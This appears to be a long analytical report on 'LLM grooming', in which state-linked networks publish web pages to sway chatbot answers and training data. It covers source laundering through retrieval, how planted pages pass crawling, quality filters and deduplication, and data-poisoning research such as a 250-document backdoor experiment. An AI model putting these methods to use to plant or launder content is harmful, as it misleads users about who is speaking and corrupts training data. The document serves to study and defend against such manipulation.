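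Timing also separates the routes. The American Sunlight Project (ASP) noticed that the Pravda site for Syria opened shortly after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. Clock Tower X's sites carried hundreds of pages of articles in the weeks after the first US and Israeli strikes on Iran. Publishing this quickly makes sense for reaching readers and live search, but makes little sense for influencing training.

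Groomers have a harder time getting feedback than ordinary propagandists, who can watch the share count. Parscale's simulated platform could provide feedback before publishing, but its usefulness depended on how closely it resembled the real systems. After publishing, the operator can question real chatbots, with mixed results. Axios asked ChatGPT about Israel and Hamas in language taken from one of the sites, and the answer cited none of the sites. The Washington Examiner could not get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite the network either. Anthropic told the newspaper that Claude relies on outside search infrastructure, so results can vary from one moment to the next. The operator can therefore learn little from a few attempts, whether they succeed or fail.

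The contract's measure of success for Clock Tower X is "sentiment movement" among the people it reaches, not citations. Axios cites a Pew survey in which 60% of Americans had an unfavourable view of Israel, up from 53% a year earlier. That doesn't show that the campaign failed, because opinion might have fallen further without it. The client can't tell from national sentiment during a war whether a set of websites changed anything.

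An operation aimed at people has to be visible to them, which helps investigators detect it. The Burke operators needed accounts to spread their posts, and OpenAI found them through the accounts they used to write those posts. Another clue was that the site called Germany's former "traffic-light coalition" the "Svetofor coalition", using the word for traffic light in Russian and several other Slavic languages. A groomer doesn't need followers or social media accounts, and so leaves fewer traces of that kind.

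Outsiders know about the Israeli sites mainly because the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) requires people who do this sort of work for a foreign government to register and label their material. A covert operator wouldn't register, and software that detects machine-written text is a poor substitute for that disclosure. Responsible Statecraft ran 12 Hanover articles through the detector GPTZero, which flagged 11 as AI-written with high confidence and the twelfth with moderate confidence. Even if the detector is always right, these results don't show whom Piro wrote the articles for, because plenty of people now use AI to write for human readers.

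### Source laundering

Source laundering happens when a claim reaches the reader without any sign that it came from a source that is doubtful or has a stake in the claim. A chatbot can do this without anyone lying, because it rewrites what it finds in its own even tone, and the claim then appears to be the chatbot's own knowledge.

The sponsor labels on the Israeli sites may not reach people who get the same material from a language model. On the filed copies of the Paxpoint and Allyvia pages, a sentence after the copyright line says Clock Tower X distributes the material on behalf of the State of Israel. A similar notice at the foot of the Hanover page names Piro, the advertising group Havas and the Israeli agency. A reader who scrolls down will find these notices, but software that extracts the main text of a web page often discards menus and footers, and a model may not repeat a legal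 notice even when it receives one.

Drop Site News asked a chatbot whether the United States would benefit from closer military cooperation with Israel. According to Democracy Now!, the chatbot answered only "Yes", and its top source was a website that Parscale's firm had made for the Israeli government. One exchange doesn't show how often this happens, and the chatbot might have given the same answer without the page. The chatbot linked to the site, but the user would have had to open the link, scroll to the bottom and then reconsider an answer that contained no argument to examine.

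Chatbot users lose other warning signs along with the site's name. A visitor who browses Paxpoint for five minutes will notice that every article favours the same side, but nobody can tell that from a single extracted paragraph. Most human readers would be suspicious of the Pravda network's clumsy machine translation, but a chatbot would probably summarise one of its articles in smooth prose.

Training hides a claim's origin more thoroughly than search does, because a claim learned in training comes with no link, and the chatbot can't reliably name its source when asked.

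Propagandists have long laundered sources, but they used to do the work themselves. OpenAI checked a sample of 36 articles that the Burke site linked to its supposed experts, and found 34 of them elsewhere on the internet. The site had credited one of these, a Migration Policy Institute article on migration policy, to an Australian professor of food science. Brandt adds in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the site listed at least three current or former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, none of whom had heard of it. This kind of laundering takes effort, and the false credits are easy to check. A groomer can leave that step to the chatbot, which already has a reputation.

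How much a planted claim influences a chatbot's user depends on what else the chatbot finds. Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, points out that a search engine lists competing sources, while a chatbot can give one combined answer, which potentially gives more influence to whatever it retrieves. This is plausible, but the same answer may include a Reuters report that contradicts the planted page and that a loyal reader of the page would never have opened. On a subject with few good sources, the chatbot may find little besides the planted page.

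### One page, several audiences

The two kinds of text are less separate than they look in the table. In Parscale's contract, the chatbot work is one part of a conventional influence campaign. According to Responsible Statecraft, at least 80% of the content must be tailored to Generation Z on TikTok, Instagram, YouTube, podcasts and similar outlets, with a minimum of 50 million impressions a month. The firm must also run search optimisation and place its messages in the outlets of Salem Media, a conservative Christian broadcaster where Parscale is an executive.

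Some coverage treats the whole contract as spending on chatbots. Drop Site News describes a $46.5 million contract to try to influence chatbots, and Democracy Now! repeats the figure as the price of the project. The contract update that Clock Tower X (2026) filed in June lists seven monthly payments of $4.5 million from April to October 2026, a total of $31.5 million, each marked "Digital Advertising". The update describes the purpose as a nationwide campaign against antisemitism and does not mention AI. Axios also reports a text messaging campaign. The filings don't show how much was spent on websites for chatbots, but a few hundred blog posts would cost far less than $46.5 million.

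Piro's case is less clear than Parscale's because its paperwork doesn't mention chatbots. Piro (2026) registered in June as an agent of Havas, acting for the Israeli advertising agency. The stated goal, quoted by Gizmodo, is to "educate the U.S. public" about Israel through publicly distributed content. The Jerusalem Post found $1 million in disclosed work orders for research, production and communications aimed at American audiences.

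The evidence for a machine audience comes from Piro's own marketing. Its website offers content "engineered for how LLMs evaluate credibility", and its co-founder Daniel Rosenberg advertised on LinkedIn that the firm had spent months working out how chatbots build their answers. This shows that Piro sells the service and makes it likely, though not certain, that Israel bought it. Alice Lee, an analyst at NewsGuard, thought the Hanover pages could reach curious Americans through either search engines or chatbots. Piro doesn't need to choose between them, because a page with clear headings and plenty of statistics suits both.

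Text written for people can also reach chatbots. According to Brandt, Meta found that people behind the Burke operation had tried to place fake research papers by invented authors on genuine academic hosting sites. The obvious aim was to impress human readers. But chatbots search those sites and developers collect text from them, so a fake paper might influence an AI answer even if the operators never thought of it. That would be misinformation contaminating a model rather than grooming, which requires the aim of influencing models.

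The Burke Institute disputes the account of its role. OpenAI could not determine how the operators in Russia were connected to a few people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences. Those people may have had quite different readers in mind.

### Search optimisation and its successor

Companies have tried to influence software with web pages since the 1990s. In search engine optimisation, a firm adjusts the headings, links and wording of a client's pages so that they rank higher on Google. The software only determines how prominently a link appears, and the firm still needs a person to see the link, click it and like what is on the page.

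Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is commercial work to make a brand or claim appear in AI answers. A hotel benefits if a chatbot recommends it, even if the traveller never opens the hotel's website. The page has to supply text that the chatbot can use, so a GEO consultant cares more about clear statements, figures and sources than about photographs or a catchy first line. Most of this work targets the retrieval route, where clients can see results quickly.

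The technique is the same whether a hotel or a government uses it. Market Brew, which worked on Parscale's sites, sells software that helps pages rank higher on Google and Bing. Rosenberg's LinkedIn post was addressed to brands that want to know what ChatGPT tells people about their product category. So a researcher who finds a page with question headings and many statistics can infer that somebody may have optimised it, but not whether that person is a propagandist or a marketer.

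Scott Stouffer, the founder of Market Brew, told Axios that nobody can persuade an AI system directly. He said the work puts a client's facts into a form that such systems are more likely to retrieve, so that the facts are "eligible to be part of" the conversation. This is a fair account of retrieval, but it is more modest than the contract's promise of "framing results". If a chatbot uses a client's page instead of five others, the client's choice of facts can frame the answer without anyone persuading the model.

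Stouffer's account also leaves out the competition between sources. An answer has room for only a few, so a page that gets in may push another one out. Search ranking has always worked this way, and few people object when one shoe shop outranks another. The objection is stronger when a sponsor's page replaces a UN report or a news agency on a question about a war.

### Is malign intent the right line?

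ASP distinguished grooming from ordinary optimisation by "malign intent". Every GEO client wants software to reproduce its narrative, so only the word "malign" separates the two, and ASP does not define it.

*Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (Hanhijärvi, 2026), a paper for the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats, borrows a French definition of information manipulation with three conditions: a coordinated campaign, false or consciously distorted information, and a political intention to cause harm. For propaganda, it requires only biased or misleading information that advances a political cause. Much material could therefore count as propaganda without being intended to cause harm.

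A mattress maker might publish fifty pages on back pain, each written so that a chatbot will recommend its product. Its aim is to sell mattresses, which is neither political nor malign in ASP's sense. If the company then moves the same pages to a site called the Sleep Research Institute and leaves its name off, its aim is still to sell mattresses. A test of intent would therefore treat the two cases alike, even though a chatbot that cites the institute will mislead people about who is recommending the mattresses.

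The test also fails with governments, because nobody agrees on the answer. Parscale told the Washington Examiner that his sites correct false Iranian claims, and called it "ethical and critical" to have accurate information in AI systems. Rosenberg told Politico much the same about Piro's work. Craig Holman of the campaign group Public Citizen considers the Israeli effort far from normal lobbying. Drop Site News points to one article on Parscale's sites asserting that most journalists in Gaza had links to terrorist organisations, and another casting doubt on the killing of the five-year-old Hind Rajab. People who disagree about the war will disagree about whether publishing those articles was malign, so an AI company applying the test would have to take a side.

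Operators' own statements don't help much in drawing these distinctions, because sincerity is hard to check and a sincere person can still plant falsehoods. Parscale believed that AI platforms drew mostly on anti-Israel material, and John Mark Dougan, the propagandist in Moscow, made the same kind of complaint about Western media. The two men work for very different clients, but both describe their work as correcting a slant someone else introduced.

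The content sometimes shows whether a site is doing honest research or publicity, but Hanover's is hard to judge. One of its reports calls the evidence that foreign funding of universities explains antisemitic incidents "weak and full of exceptions", although Benjamin Netanyahu has promoted that theory. An honest researcher would publish this, but so would a clever publicist who wanted the site to look independent. The sentence may be accurate either way, and if it is, a chatbot that repeated it would not be misinforming anyone.

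Campaign groups raise a different difficulty. An animal welfare charity might publish essays in the hope that future models will learn to give weight to animal suffering. It would be promoting an outlook more than a claim, and doing so through training, which removes the label showing where the text came from. Its supporters could fairly reply that every author hopes to influence readers, and that models already learn from cookbooks and farming magazines whose writers never asked anyone's permission.

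That defence works well for twenty essays under the charity's name, but less well for 100,000 written by a language model in the voices of invented farmers, nurses and schoolchildren. Training responds to how often a pattern appears, so the charity would be faking evidence of what people think, however good its cause.

A health agency might publish the same vaccine advice on hundreds of pages, in thirty languages, in a format that chatbots handle well, and want models to repeat it. Only the absence of malice keeps this from counting as grooming under the plain definition, which shows how broad that definition is. Most people would want the agency to go ahead. The advice rests on evidence that others can check, the agency signs it, and nobody would mistake hundreds of pages on one official website for hundreds of independent opinions.

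These cases suggest looking at conduct before motive. An outsider can often tell whether a publisher hides who is speaking, makes one voice look like many, or misstates its evidence, without knowing what anyone intended. The Pravda network does the first two, since it doesn't name its operators and copies the same material onto dozens of sites. The Burke site put real people's names on work they hadn't written. A charity or health agency that publishes under its own name is unlikely to raise these concerns.

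Hanover falls in between. It discloses its sponsor, but in a notice at the foot of the page. Its reports have no bylines and appear under the name of an institute, which Lee called "perfect mimicry" of an American think tank. If Piro put "Published for the Government of Israel" in the first sentence of every report, a chatbot would be much more likely to mention the sponsor. Most of the complaint about deception would then no longer apply, though the complaint about selective evidence still would.

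Judging by conduct also has a drawback. A site that is accurate, one-sided and openly labelled would pass, so a government with a large budget could publish thousands of such pages on subjects where its opponents can afford only a few. Rich governments and companies have always been able to buy more advertising, but now a chatbot may condense both sides' pages into one short answer. The company that runs the chatbot, not the publishers, decides how much weight each side gets in that answer.

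## How planted pages get from a website into a training set

Before a model can learn from a planted page, a crawler has to find the page and save a copy, other programs have to turn that copy into plain text, and the developer's filters have to keep the text. The standard steps test whether a page is reachable, readable and different from what the developer already has, but not whether it is true.

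Companies rarely publish what their own crawlers collect, so most of the evidence concerns Common Crawl. At least 64% of 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 were trained on filtered versions of Common Crawl's data, according to a Mozilla Foundation study cited on its *About* page. In an audit published in April 2026, DFRLab searched the archive for pages from Russian and Chinese influence operations, then tested whether one large model could reproduce them.

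### Finding the page

A crawler starts with a list of known addresses and follows the links on each page to new ones. It can't visit every page, so it has to prioritize. CCBot, the crawler that fills Common Crawl, relies on two scores that Common Crawl calculates from the links between sites. PageRank gives a site a high score if other high-scoring sites link to it. Harmonic centrality adds up, for every other site, one divided by the number of links between it and the site being scored. A site one link away adds 1, a site four links away adds 1/4, and a site with no connecting path adds nothing. Propaganda sites that link only to one another will score badly, but links from well-connected outside sites will raise their scores.

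A publisher can also give the crawler a sitemap, a file that lists a site's pages. According to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*, CCBot uses any sitemap that a site announces in its robots.txt file. The crawler generally archives only a random selection of a site's pages.

DFRLab attributes the Pravda network's presence in the archive partly to the way its operators set up these two files. The sitemap leads a crawler to the older articles that the network's homepages often fail to load. The sitemap is weak evidence that the operators had AI developers in mind, because ordinary publishers supply sitemaps for Google and much publishing software generates them automatically.

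Common Crawl held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab thinks the crawler had probably given the domain a higher rating. That is plausible, because by June 2024 the operators had begun moving their sites from separate domains to subdomains of news-pravda.com, so new links would increasingly point to one domain. The move may also make the rise look steeper than it was, because the English site was previously at pravda-en.com and a count for the new domain would miss any copies saved from the old one.

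The site was publishing articles much faster than the archive was collecting them. At the rate the American Sunlight Project (ASP) measured on the network's US site in January 2025, 40,000 articles would take about 23 days to publish.

### Permission to crawl

Site owners can use robots.txt, a convention dating from 1994, to bar a crawler from all or part of a site or to set a minimum delay between its visits. The file works only if the crawler obeys it, as CCBot does. A firmer option is to set the server to refuse any visitor that identifies itself as an AI crawler.

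Many newspapers now block AI crawlers, which a propagandist has no reason to do. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with a valid robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones blocked at least one AI crawler completely, against 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Between 40% and 50% of the reputable sites restricted CCBot. In archived copies of the files, the share of reputable sites blocking at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% by May 2025.

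Neglect probably explains much of why misinformation sites are open to crawlers. About a quarter of those still online had no valid robots.txt file, and a crawler may treat a missing file as permission. But Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that servers at 9.8% of misinformation sites refused both of the Anthropic crawler names tested, compared with 16.9% of reputable sites.

Reputable publishers can also drop out of the archive unintentionally. Burns (2026) warns in *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit* that security software and the networks that deliver web pages now often block AI crawlers by default. His guide, which Common Crawl publishes free for marketers, explains how to check for this, and propagandists could use it to check their own sites.

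Common Crawl's page about itself cites a 2025 paper which found that a model loses almost no general knowledge when its training data respects these opt-outs. That is reassuring for subjects like chemistry or geography, which thousands of open pages cover, but less so for last month's fighting in a Ukrainian town, where newspapers that refuse crawlers may have done most of the reliable reporting.

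### From a saved page to plain text

CCBot saves the server's full reply, including the HTML code that defines the page's layout. Common Crawl also publishes a version with only the plain text. Developers can use that version or run their own extraction software on the raw pages, usually to keep the article and discard menus, advertisements and footers.

A website's design can accidentally keep its propaganda out of the crawl. Glassbridge is Google's name for a network of Chinese public relations firms that distribute Chinese state media under other names. A traditional news site's server sends a page that already contains the article. The Glassbridge sites send a nearly empty page with JavaScript that fetches and displays the article in the reader's browser. CCBot doesn't run JavaScript, so it saves only the nearly empty page. DFRLab checked several archived Glassbridge pages and found no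 article text in any of them.

DFRLab concluded that this contamination was unlikely to spread further. That is fair for models whose developers rely on Common Crawl, but a company's own crawler may run scripts, as Google's search crawler does, and would then collect the articles.

The same Glassbridge domains host press releases that advertisers and others pay to distribute. The servers send these as ordinary HTML, so their text does appear in the archive. This makes the paid releases easier to collect than the propaganda, though apparently nobody planned it.

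Crawlers can also collect text behind paywalls that rely on JavaScript. Some newspapers send the whole article and then use a script to cover it with a request to subscribe. In *Inquiry Regarding Web Crawling Practices and Access Permissions* (Nayak and Lindahl, 2025), a mailing list exchange, Common Crawl's Greg Lindahl explains that its crawler, CCBot, never logs in or sends cookies. If a paywall depends on JavaScript and robots.txt doesn't block CCBot, the crawler can't detect the paywall.

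### Sorting by language and quality

Developers next label each document by language, usually with a small program that compares its words and letter patterns with samples of known languages. This step rarely stops a planted article, although some developers discard documents that the program can't label with confidence. Its main effect is to group the article with others in the same language, which determines how large a share of that group it forms. Labelling is still unreliable in smaller languages, so Common Crawl and several partners released a new test for it in early 2026, with more than 350,000 lines of web text that volunteers had labelled.

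Quality filters come next. *TildeOpen LLM* describes the rules that the Latvian company Tilde used for its model. Its software drops a document if any of these things is true, among others:

- It has fewer than 50 words.
- Capital letters make up more than 23% of its characters, or digits more than 11%.
- Very common words, such as "the" and "of", make up less than 8% of the text.

The first rule would remove some of the short Telegram posts that the Pravda network copies. A machine-translated TASS report would probably pass all the rules, because even a clumsy translation has normal punctuation and many common words.

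Tilde's checks on whole websites are a bigger obstacle. Its staff reviewed the 300 most frequent domains in each language and removed some sources entirely, including sites full of poor machine translation. They also removed sources with more than four subdomains, because these typically contain spam. That rule would exclude news-pravda.com and its dozens of country sites, regardless of their politics, if it counts every prefix under a domain, but not if it counts only the prefixes within a single web address. Tilde also used separate filters against propaganda, but a developer without them would depend on rules like these.

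Other developers use a trained model to score each document and keep the best. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched one dataset scored this way, NVIDIA's Nemotron, for pages from domains he associated with the Pravda network. He found 2 such documents per million in the part rated low quality and 30 per million in the part rated high quality. Brandizzi, who has worked on training data for language models, suggested that quality filters may struggle to recognise subtle propaganda.

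The pages may not have been propaganda. Brandizzi first searched for any web address containing "pravda", then assembled a list of 306 domains. He counted nearly two million matching documents in Common Crawl for 2024 alone. Across all years, 34% of his matches were in Ukrainian and another 34% in Slovak. *Pravda* is also the name of a long-established Slovak daily, and *Ukrainska Pravda* is one of Ukraine's best-known news sites. If his search picked up newspapers like these, a good quality filter should rate many of the pages highly. He estimated that only 2.68% of the documents were "hardcore propaganda". His figures therefore don't show that two million planted pages entered the archive in a year. They also can't be used to check DFRLab's count of English pages, because he did not analyse English.

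### Deduplication and repetition

Common Crawl acknowledges in its statistics that the raw archive contains many duplicates. Sites copy one another, and the crawler returns to pages it has already saved. By early 2023, the archive held 240 billion captures of 70 billion distinct addresses, about 3.4 per address (Nagel, 2023, *Common Crawl*). Developers remove duplicates to save computing time and to stop models memorising whole passages.

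Identical lines are easy to remove. Tilde's software ignores capitalization and punctuation when it compares lines, so a copy that differs only in those is still removed. To find text that is merely similar, the software splits each paragraph into overlapping five-word sequences, so a 20-word paragraph has 16. If more than half of a paragraph's sequences have already appeared elsewhere, the software marks the paragraph as a duplicate. If more than half of a document's paragraphs are duplicates, it marks the whole document.

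If a copy changes one word in the middle of a 20-word paragraph, the five sequences containing that word no longer match, but the other 11 of the 16, or 69%, still do, so the software catches the copy. A translation shares almost no sequences with the original, so the method can't detect it. A thorough rewrite in the same language can also go undetected.

Deduplication undoes much of the Pravda network's copying. If the operators put one English article on 40 sites, and the developer compares all English documents with one another, only one copy remains. But the extra copies can still help the article enter the archive, because CCBot saves only a sample of each site. If every copy had an independent 5% chance of being archived, the chance that at least one would get in would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. ASP argued that a larger set of pages is more likely to end up in a model, and in this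 limited sense it was right.

Translation increases the number of copies that can survive deduplication. ASP cites an earlier finding by the European Digital Media Observatory that the same article on Romanian politics appeared in translation on several Pravda sites. Ten translations of an article can leave ten documents in a multilingual training set, even if the operators presumably added languages only to reach more countries.

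Even exact copies sometimes survive, because comparing every document with every other takes a lot of computation. Tilde ran its similarity check across the full dataset in most languages, but the French and German collections were too large, so it checked each source dataset separately. The same French article could therefore remain once in each source dataset. For English, Tilde relied on whatever deduplication the compilers of its source datasets had already done.

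Deduplication also removes honest repetition. If 200 newspapers print the same Reuters report about a battle and there are 40 copies of a Pravda article, deduplication may leave one of each in the training set, reducing a five-to-one ratio in Reuters' favour to one to one. In practice, many of the newspapers rewrite the report or add their own reporting, so more of their versions stay in.

### Shares of a crawl, a subject and a language

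Common Crawl's *November 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025) lists that month's crawl at 2.29 billion pages. Forty thousand English-language Pravda pages equal 0.0017% of that total, or about one page in 57,000. English accounts for roughly 41% of a recent crawl, according to Burns, so they would be about 0.004% of the English pages.

Both percentages are probably too high for a single crawl, because the 40,000 pages built up over several crawls. Common Crawl (2026) explains that its crawler returns less and less often to pages that don't change, so most of a site's old articles will be missing from any given month. However, DFRLab's figure leaves out the network's sites in other languages.

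A model answering a question about a particular event draws mostly on text about that event, so planted pages' share of the text on a subject can matter more than their share of the whole crawl. The first row of this table uses real figures. The other rows use invented figures for a crawl in which 1,000 ordinary pages and 400 Pravda pages mention the same laboratory in a small Ukrainian town.

| Pages counted | Pravda pages | Other pages | Pravda share |
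|---|---|---|---|
| The whole crawl | 40,000 | 2.29 billion | 0.0017% |
| Pages about the laboratory | 400 | 1,000 | 29% |
| The same pages after deduplication | 40 | 600 | 6% |
| As above, if half the other pages come from sites that refuse the crawler | 40 | 300 | 12% |

In this example, deduplication reduces the planted share more than the newspapers' refusals increase it. With less copying and more translation, the refusals could have the larger effect.

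The amount of text available in a language has a similar effect. After cleaning, Tilde had 397.4 billion tokens of English, 9.8 billion of Latvian and 0.5 billion of Maltese. Suppose 40,000 planted pages of 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens, survived the filters in one of these languages. They would make up 0.005% of the English text, 0.2% of the Latvian or 4% of the Maltese. A network that machine-translates everything can produce 40,000 pages in Maltese about as easily as in English, and more easily than Maltese journalists can write that many.

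The last step before training is sampling, in which the developer decides how often the model will train on each kind of text. Tilde repeats text in small languages up to about 2.5 times so that English doesn't crowd them out. This increases its Latvian text from 9.8 billion to 22.9 billion tokens, and from 0.5% to 1.1% of the total. Planted and genuine Latvian pages are repeated equally, so the planted share of the Latvian text stays the same. But the model trains on a planted Latvian article more than twice on average, compared with only once for an English one.

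### Testing whether a model learned the text

Finding a page in Common Crawl doesn't show that any model trained on it, so DFRLab ran a completion test on Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. The testers gave it the opening sentence of a known article and let it continue. They used a base model, which has been through pretraining but not the later training that turns it into a chatbot, because chatbots tend to answer or comment on a sentence instead of continuing it.

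If a model continues a text exactly for a long stretch, that is strong evidence that the text was in its training data. Even with a 90% chance of predicting each token correctly, a model would get 100 in a row right only about once in 38,000 attempts.

| Material | What Common Crawl held | Result of the completion test |
|---|---|---|
| English-language Pravda site | 37 articles in November 2024, about 40,000 a year later | Most articles were too recent to test |
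| An RT article from January 2023 | At least 17 captures during 2023 | Almost word for word |
| RRN, a site of the Russian Doppelgänger operation | Nearly 10,000 pages by the end of 2023 | Nothing reproduced |
| Articles on Glassbridge sites | Empty pages in the spot checks | Nothing reproduced |
| Press releases linked to Glassbridge | Readable text | One release almost word for word, and some contact details |

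The RT article repeated a Kremlin falsehood about US-Ukrainian biological laboratories. DFRLab thought the model had probably learned the article so well because Common Crawl had archived it so often. That is plausible, but Meta does its own deduplication, which should have reduced the 17 identical captures. Some may have survived because the software didn't compare every crawl with every other. Other websites may also have copied the article, as they often do with RT's output, and added their own headlines and text around it.

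The press release came from CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster, and promoted a documentary on the 20th anniversary of the Iraq War. DFRLab reports that the model reproduced the release almost word for word and kept giving the correct title, "The Legacy of War", when the testers changed its settings. A model could guess that title without having seen the release, so the longer match is better evidence that the release was in the training data. DFRLab credits its image of the release to PR Newswire, a commercial distribution service, so the model may have learned the text from PR Newswire or one of its many customers instead of a Glassbridge site. In other tests, the model gave a company's phone number and web address when prompted with its name. These details are hard to guess, so they show that promotional text got through Meta's filters, whatever site it came from.

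Failures are harder to interpret. DFRLab concluded from the RRN result that Doppelgänger had made little progress in compromising language models, and that being in Common Crawl is not enough to get text into a model. The second conclusion is surely right in general, since developers discard much of what they download, but this test can't establish it. Meta may have filtered RRN out, or it may equally have trained on thousands of RRN articles that each appeared only once and that the model never learned to recite. A model can absorb a claim or a slant from text it cannot reproduce, so the test misses the influence a groomer would care about most.

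The test also provides no evidence about the Pravda network, which the audit names in its title. Llama's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles and eleven months before the archive's 37 articles. DFRLab acknowledges this and points out that the model is about two generations old. It chose Llama because companies seldom release base models of this size. Its statement that propaganda has already compromised training data is well supported for the RT article. For the Pravda network, the audit shows only that tens of thousands of pages are in the archive, available to any developer who downloads it and doesn't remove them.

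DFRLab does not report how many articles it tried, so we can't calculate a success rate. A larger test would give the model the openings of hundreds of RT articles, along with openings from a comparison set published after the model's training cutoff. Searching a published training set directly avoids the problem of memorisation. Researchers have done this for Chinese state text in CulturaX, one of the web datasets that Tilde used.

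### Entry through other sites

Planted claims can also enter a training set through pages that the planter doesn't control, such as news articles and encyclopedia entries that quote the Pravda network or link to it. A link can lead a crawler to the network's own page and raise the domain's score, but text extraction usually strips out the address, so the model learns little from the link. A quotation or paraphrase puts the claim into someone else's article, so a developer who blocks every Pravda domain will still collect it. If the writer has reworded the claim, deduplication won't remove it either.

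ISD reviewed one linking page from each of 303 English-language sites, and most treated the Pravda article as credible. Another 11% mentioned the Russian origin without explaining the operation behind it, and only 3% explained it properly. Thirty-four of the sites that presented the network as reliable had more than a million visits a month, and the pages included articles in The Atlantic, Politico and Forbes. A link from a page that debunks the network can also help it because, as ISD notes, search engines treat links as signals of trust whatever the writer meant. CCBot's scores are also based on links, so they probably have the same weakness.

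More than three quarters of the pages came from commentary sites, including personal blogs. More of this material probably enters training sets through blogs than through famous newspapers, partly because there are more blogs and partly because many newspapers block AI crawlers.

Wikipedia matters more than its size suggests, because developers value it and often give it extra weight in training. DFRLab's study of Pravda links on Wikipedia uses OpenAI's GPT-3 as an example. Wikipedia supplied about 3 billion of the 499 billion tokens collected for that model, or 0.6%, but OpenAI weighted it to make up 3% of the training mix.

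DFRLab counted 1,907 links to the network, including 922 on Russian-language pages, 580 on Ukrainian ones and 133 on English ones. Most led to the network's older sites, especially crimea-news.com, and many supported biographies or chronologies. On Ukrainian Wikipedia, some of the articles documented Russian military losses, which the Kremlin probably would not want to publicise. An editor who cites crimea-news.com for the date of a regional election has used a bad source, but the date may well be right. DFRLab calls the citations a way of laundering content and suggests that they were strategic, but a count of links can't show how many false claims entered Wikipedia or whether anyone coordinated the editors.

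These citations probably do little to lead Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, to the network. Wikipedia marks its outgoing links "nofollow", a label for links that search engines shouldn't count as endorsements, and Common Crawl says CCBot honours it. The risk comes from the sentences editors write based on the source. Other editors can delete those sentences, but Common Crawl doesn't alter its existing archives. A developer who combines several years of crawls may therefore train on both the corrected article and an earlier version with the deleted sentences.

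## What planted text does to a model during training

Once a planted article passes a developer's filters, its effect on the model depends largely on what else the training data contains about the subject. In one experiment, 250 documents taught models of very different sizes a new behavior, because nothing else in the data concerned it. A claim about a well-known subject has to compete with true text, which most experiments on false claims have left out.

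### How repetition changes a prediction

In a simplified example, the words "The laboratory in the town made" can be followed only by "vaccines", which is true, or "weapons", which a propagandist has planted on many pages. The model gives the false word probability q and the true word probability 1 − q. During training, each page with the false version pushes q up with a strength proportional to 1 − q, so the push is strongest when q is low. Each page with the true version pushes q down with a strength proportional to q.

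At first this favours the propagandist. If q is 0.01, each false page pushes 99 times as hard as each true page pushes back. The advantage shrinks as q rises, and if a fraction f of the pages are false, the pushes cancel out when

f × (1 − q) = (1 − f) × q

The solution is q = f, meaning that with enough training, the model gives the false word a probability equal to its share of the pages. If 6% of the pages have "weapons", the model gives that word a probability of 6%. A chatbot that always wrote the most probable word would keep answering "vaccines" until the false pages outnumbered the true ones.

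The calculation simplifies real training, where the same sentence rarely appears over and over and the model's prediction also depends on what it has learned about laboratories in general. But it still shows why the planted share of the text on one subject matters more than the planted share of the whole corpus.

Models also forget some of what they learn during training. According to *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), each appearance of a fact slightly raises its probability, but part of that gain fades as training moves on to other text. The fading follows a power law, fast at first and then slower. A fact that appears only a few times in a long training run may therefore have almost no lasting effect. Models trained on duplicated text forgot faster, which is another reason copying one article many times is a poor way to influence training.

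In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether training favours the truth when true and false text are equally common. The training data contained 5,000 maths problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only matched frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the wrong solutions contained random errors, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct one 59%. When all the errors followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution got between 43.5% and 48.8%, depending on the model's size. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter.

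Propaganda is more like the consistent rule, because it repeats one version of events, while honest reporters' mistakes tend to differ from one another. So the training calculation alone probably offers little protection against a coordinated falsehood. This evidence is only suggestive, because a maths problem has far fewer connections to other facts than an event in a war. Consistency also doesn't always protect an error, since in another of Krestnikov's tests the correct solution got 55.6% against a single consistent rule.

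A model is more likely to repeat a planted claim if the wording varies, because the model learns to predict words in context. A thousand copies of one sentence mainly teach it to complete that sentence. If the claim appears in a news report, an interview, a timeline and a forum argument, the model learns to connect the claim with its subject in several contexts, one of which may resemble a user's question.

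Later training can weaken the claim. True pages on the subject lower q directly. Unrelated pages can also lower it, because each adjustment changes weights that the claim depends on. Post-training, which comes last, can hide the claim without erasing it.

### Poison share and document count

Researchers describe the amount of planted text in two ways. The poison share is the number of planted tokens divided by the number of all training tokens. The document count is the number of planted documents, however large the rest of the data is. A thousand articles of 500 tokens each have a poison share of 0.005% in a corpus of ten billion tokens, but only 0.000005% in one of ten trillion. As training sets grow, planting becomes harder if success depends on poison share, but easier if it depends on document count, because a larger crawl takes in more places where somebody can publish.

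Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the success of a simple backdoor depended on the number of poisoned documents. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, in most cases on about 20 tokens per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data, each consisting of ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. Models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger when the data included 250 poisoned documents, but none did with 100.

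The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. If the attack's success had depended on this share, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents to match the smallest. The researchers got a similar result with a backdoor that made an existing model switch from English to German.

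The trigger phrase appears only on the planted pages, so gibberish follows it everywhere it occurs, and f is 1. Adding twenty times more clean text does not change f, because none of the new pages contains the trigger. The war in Ukraine, however, is also discussed on pages that nobody planted. If a million other pages in the corpus discuss who started it, 250 planted articles make up 0.025% of the text on the question, and each new honest article lowers that share. The trigger result therefore does not show that 250 articles can change what a model says about the war.

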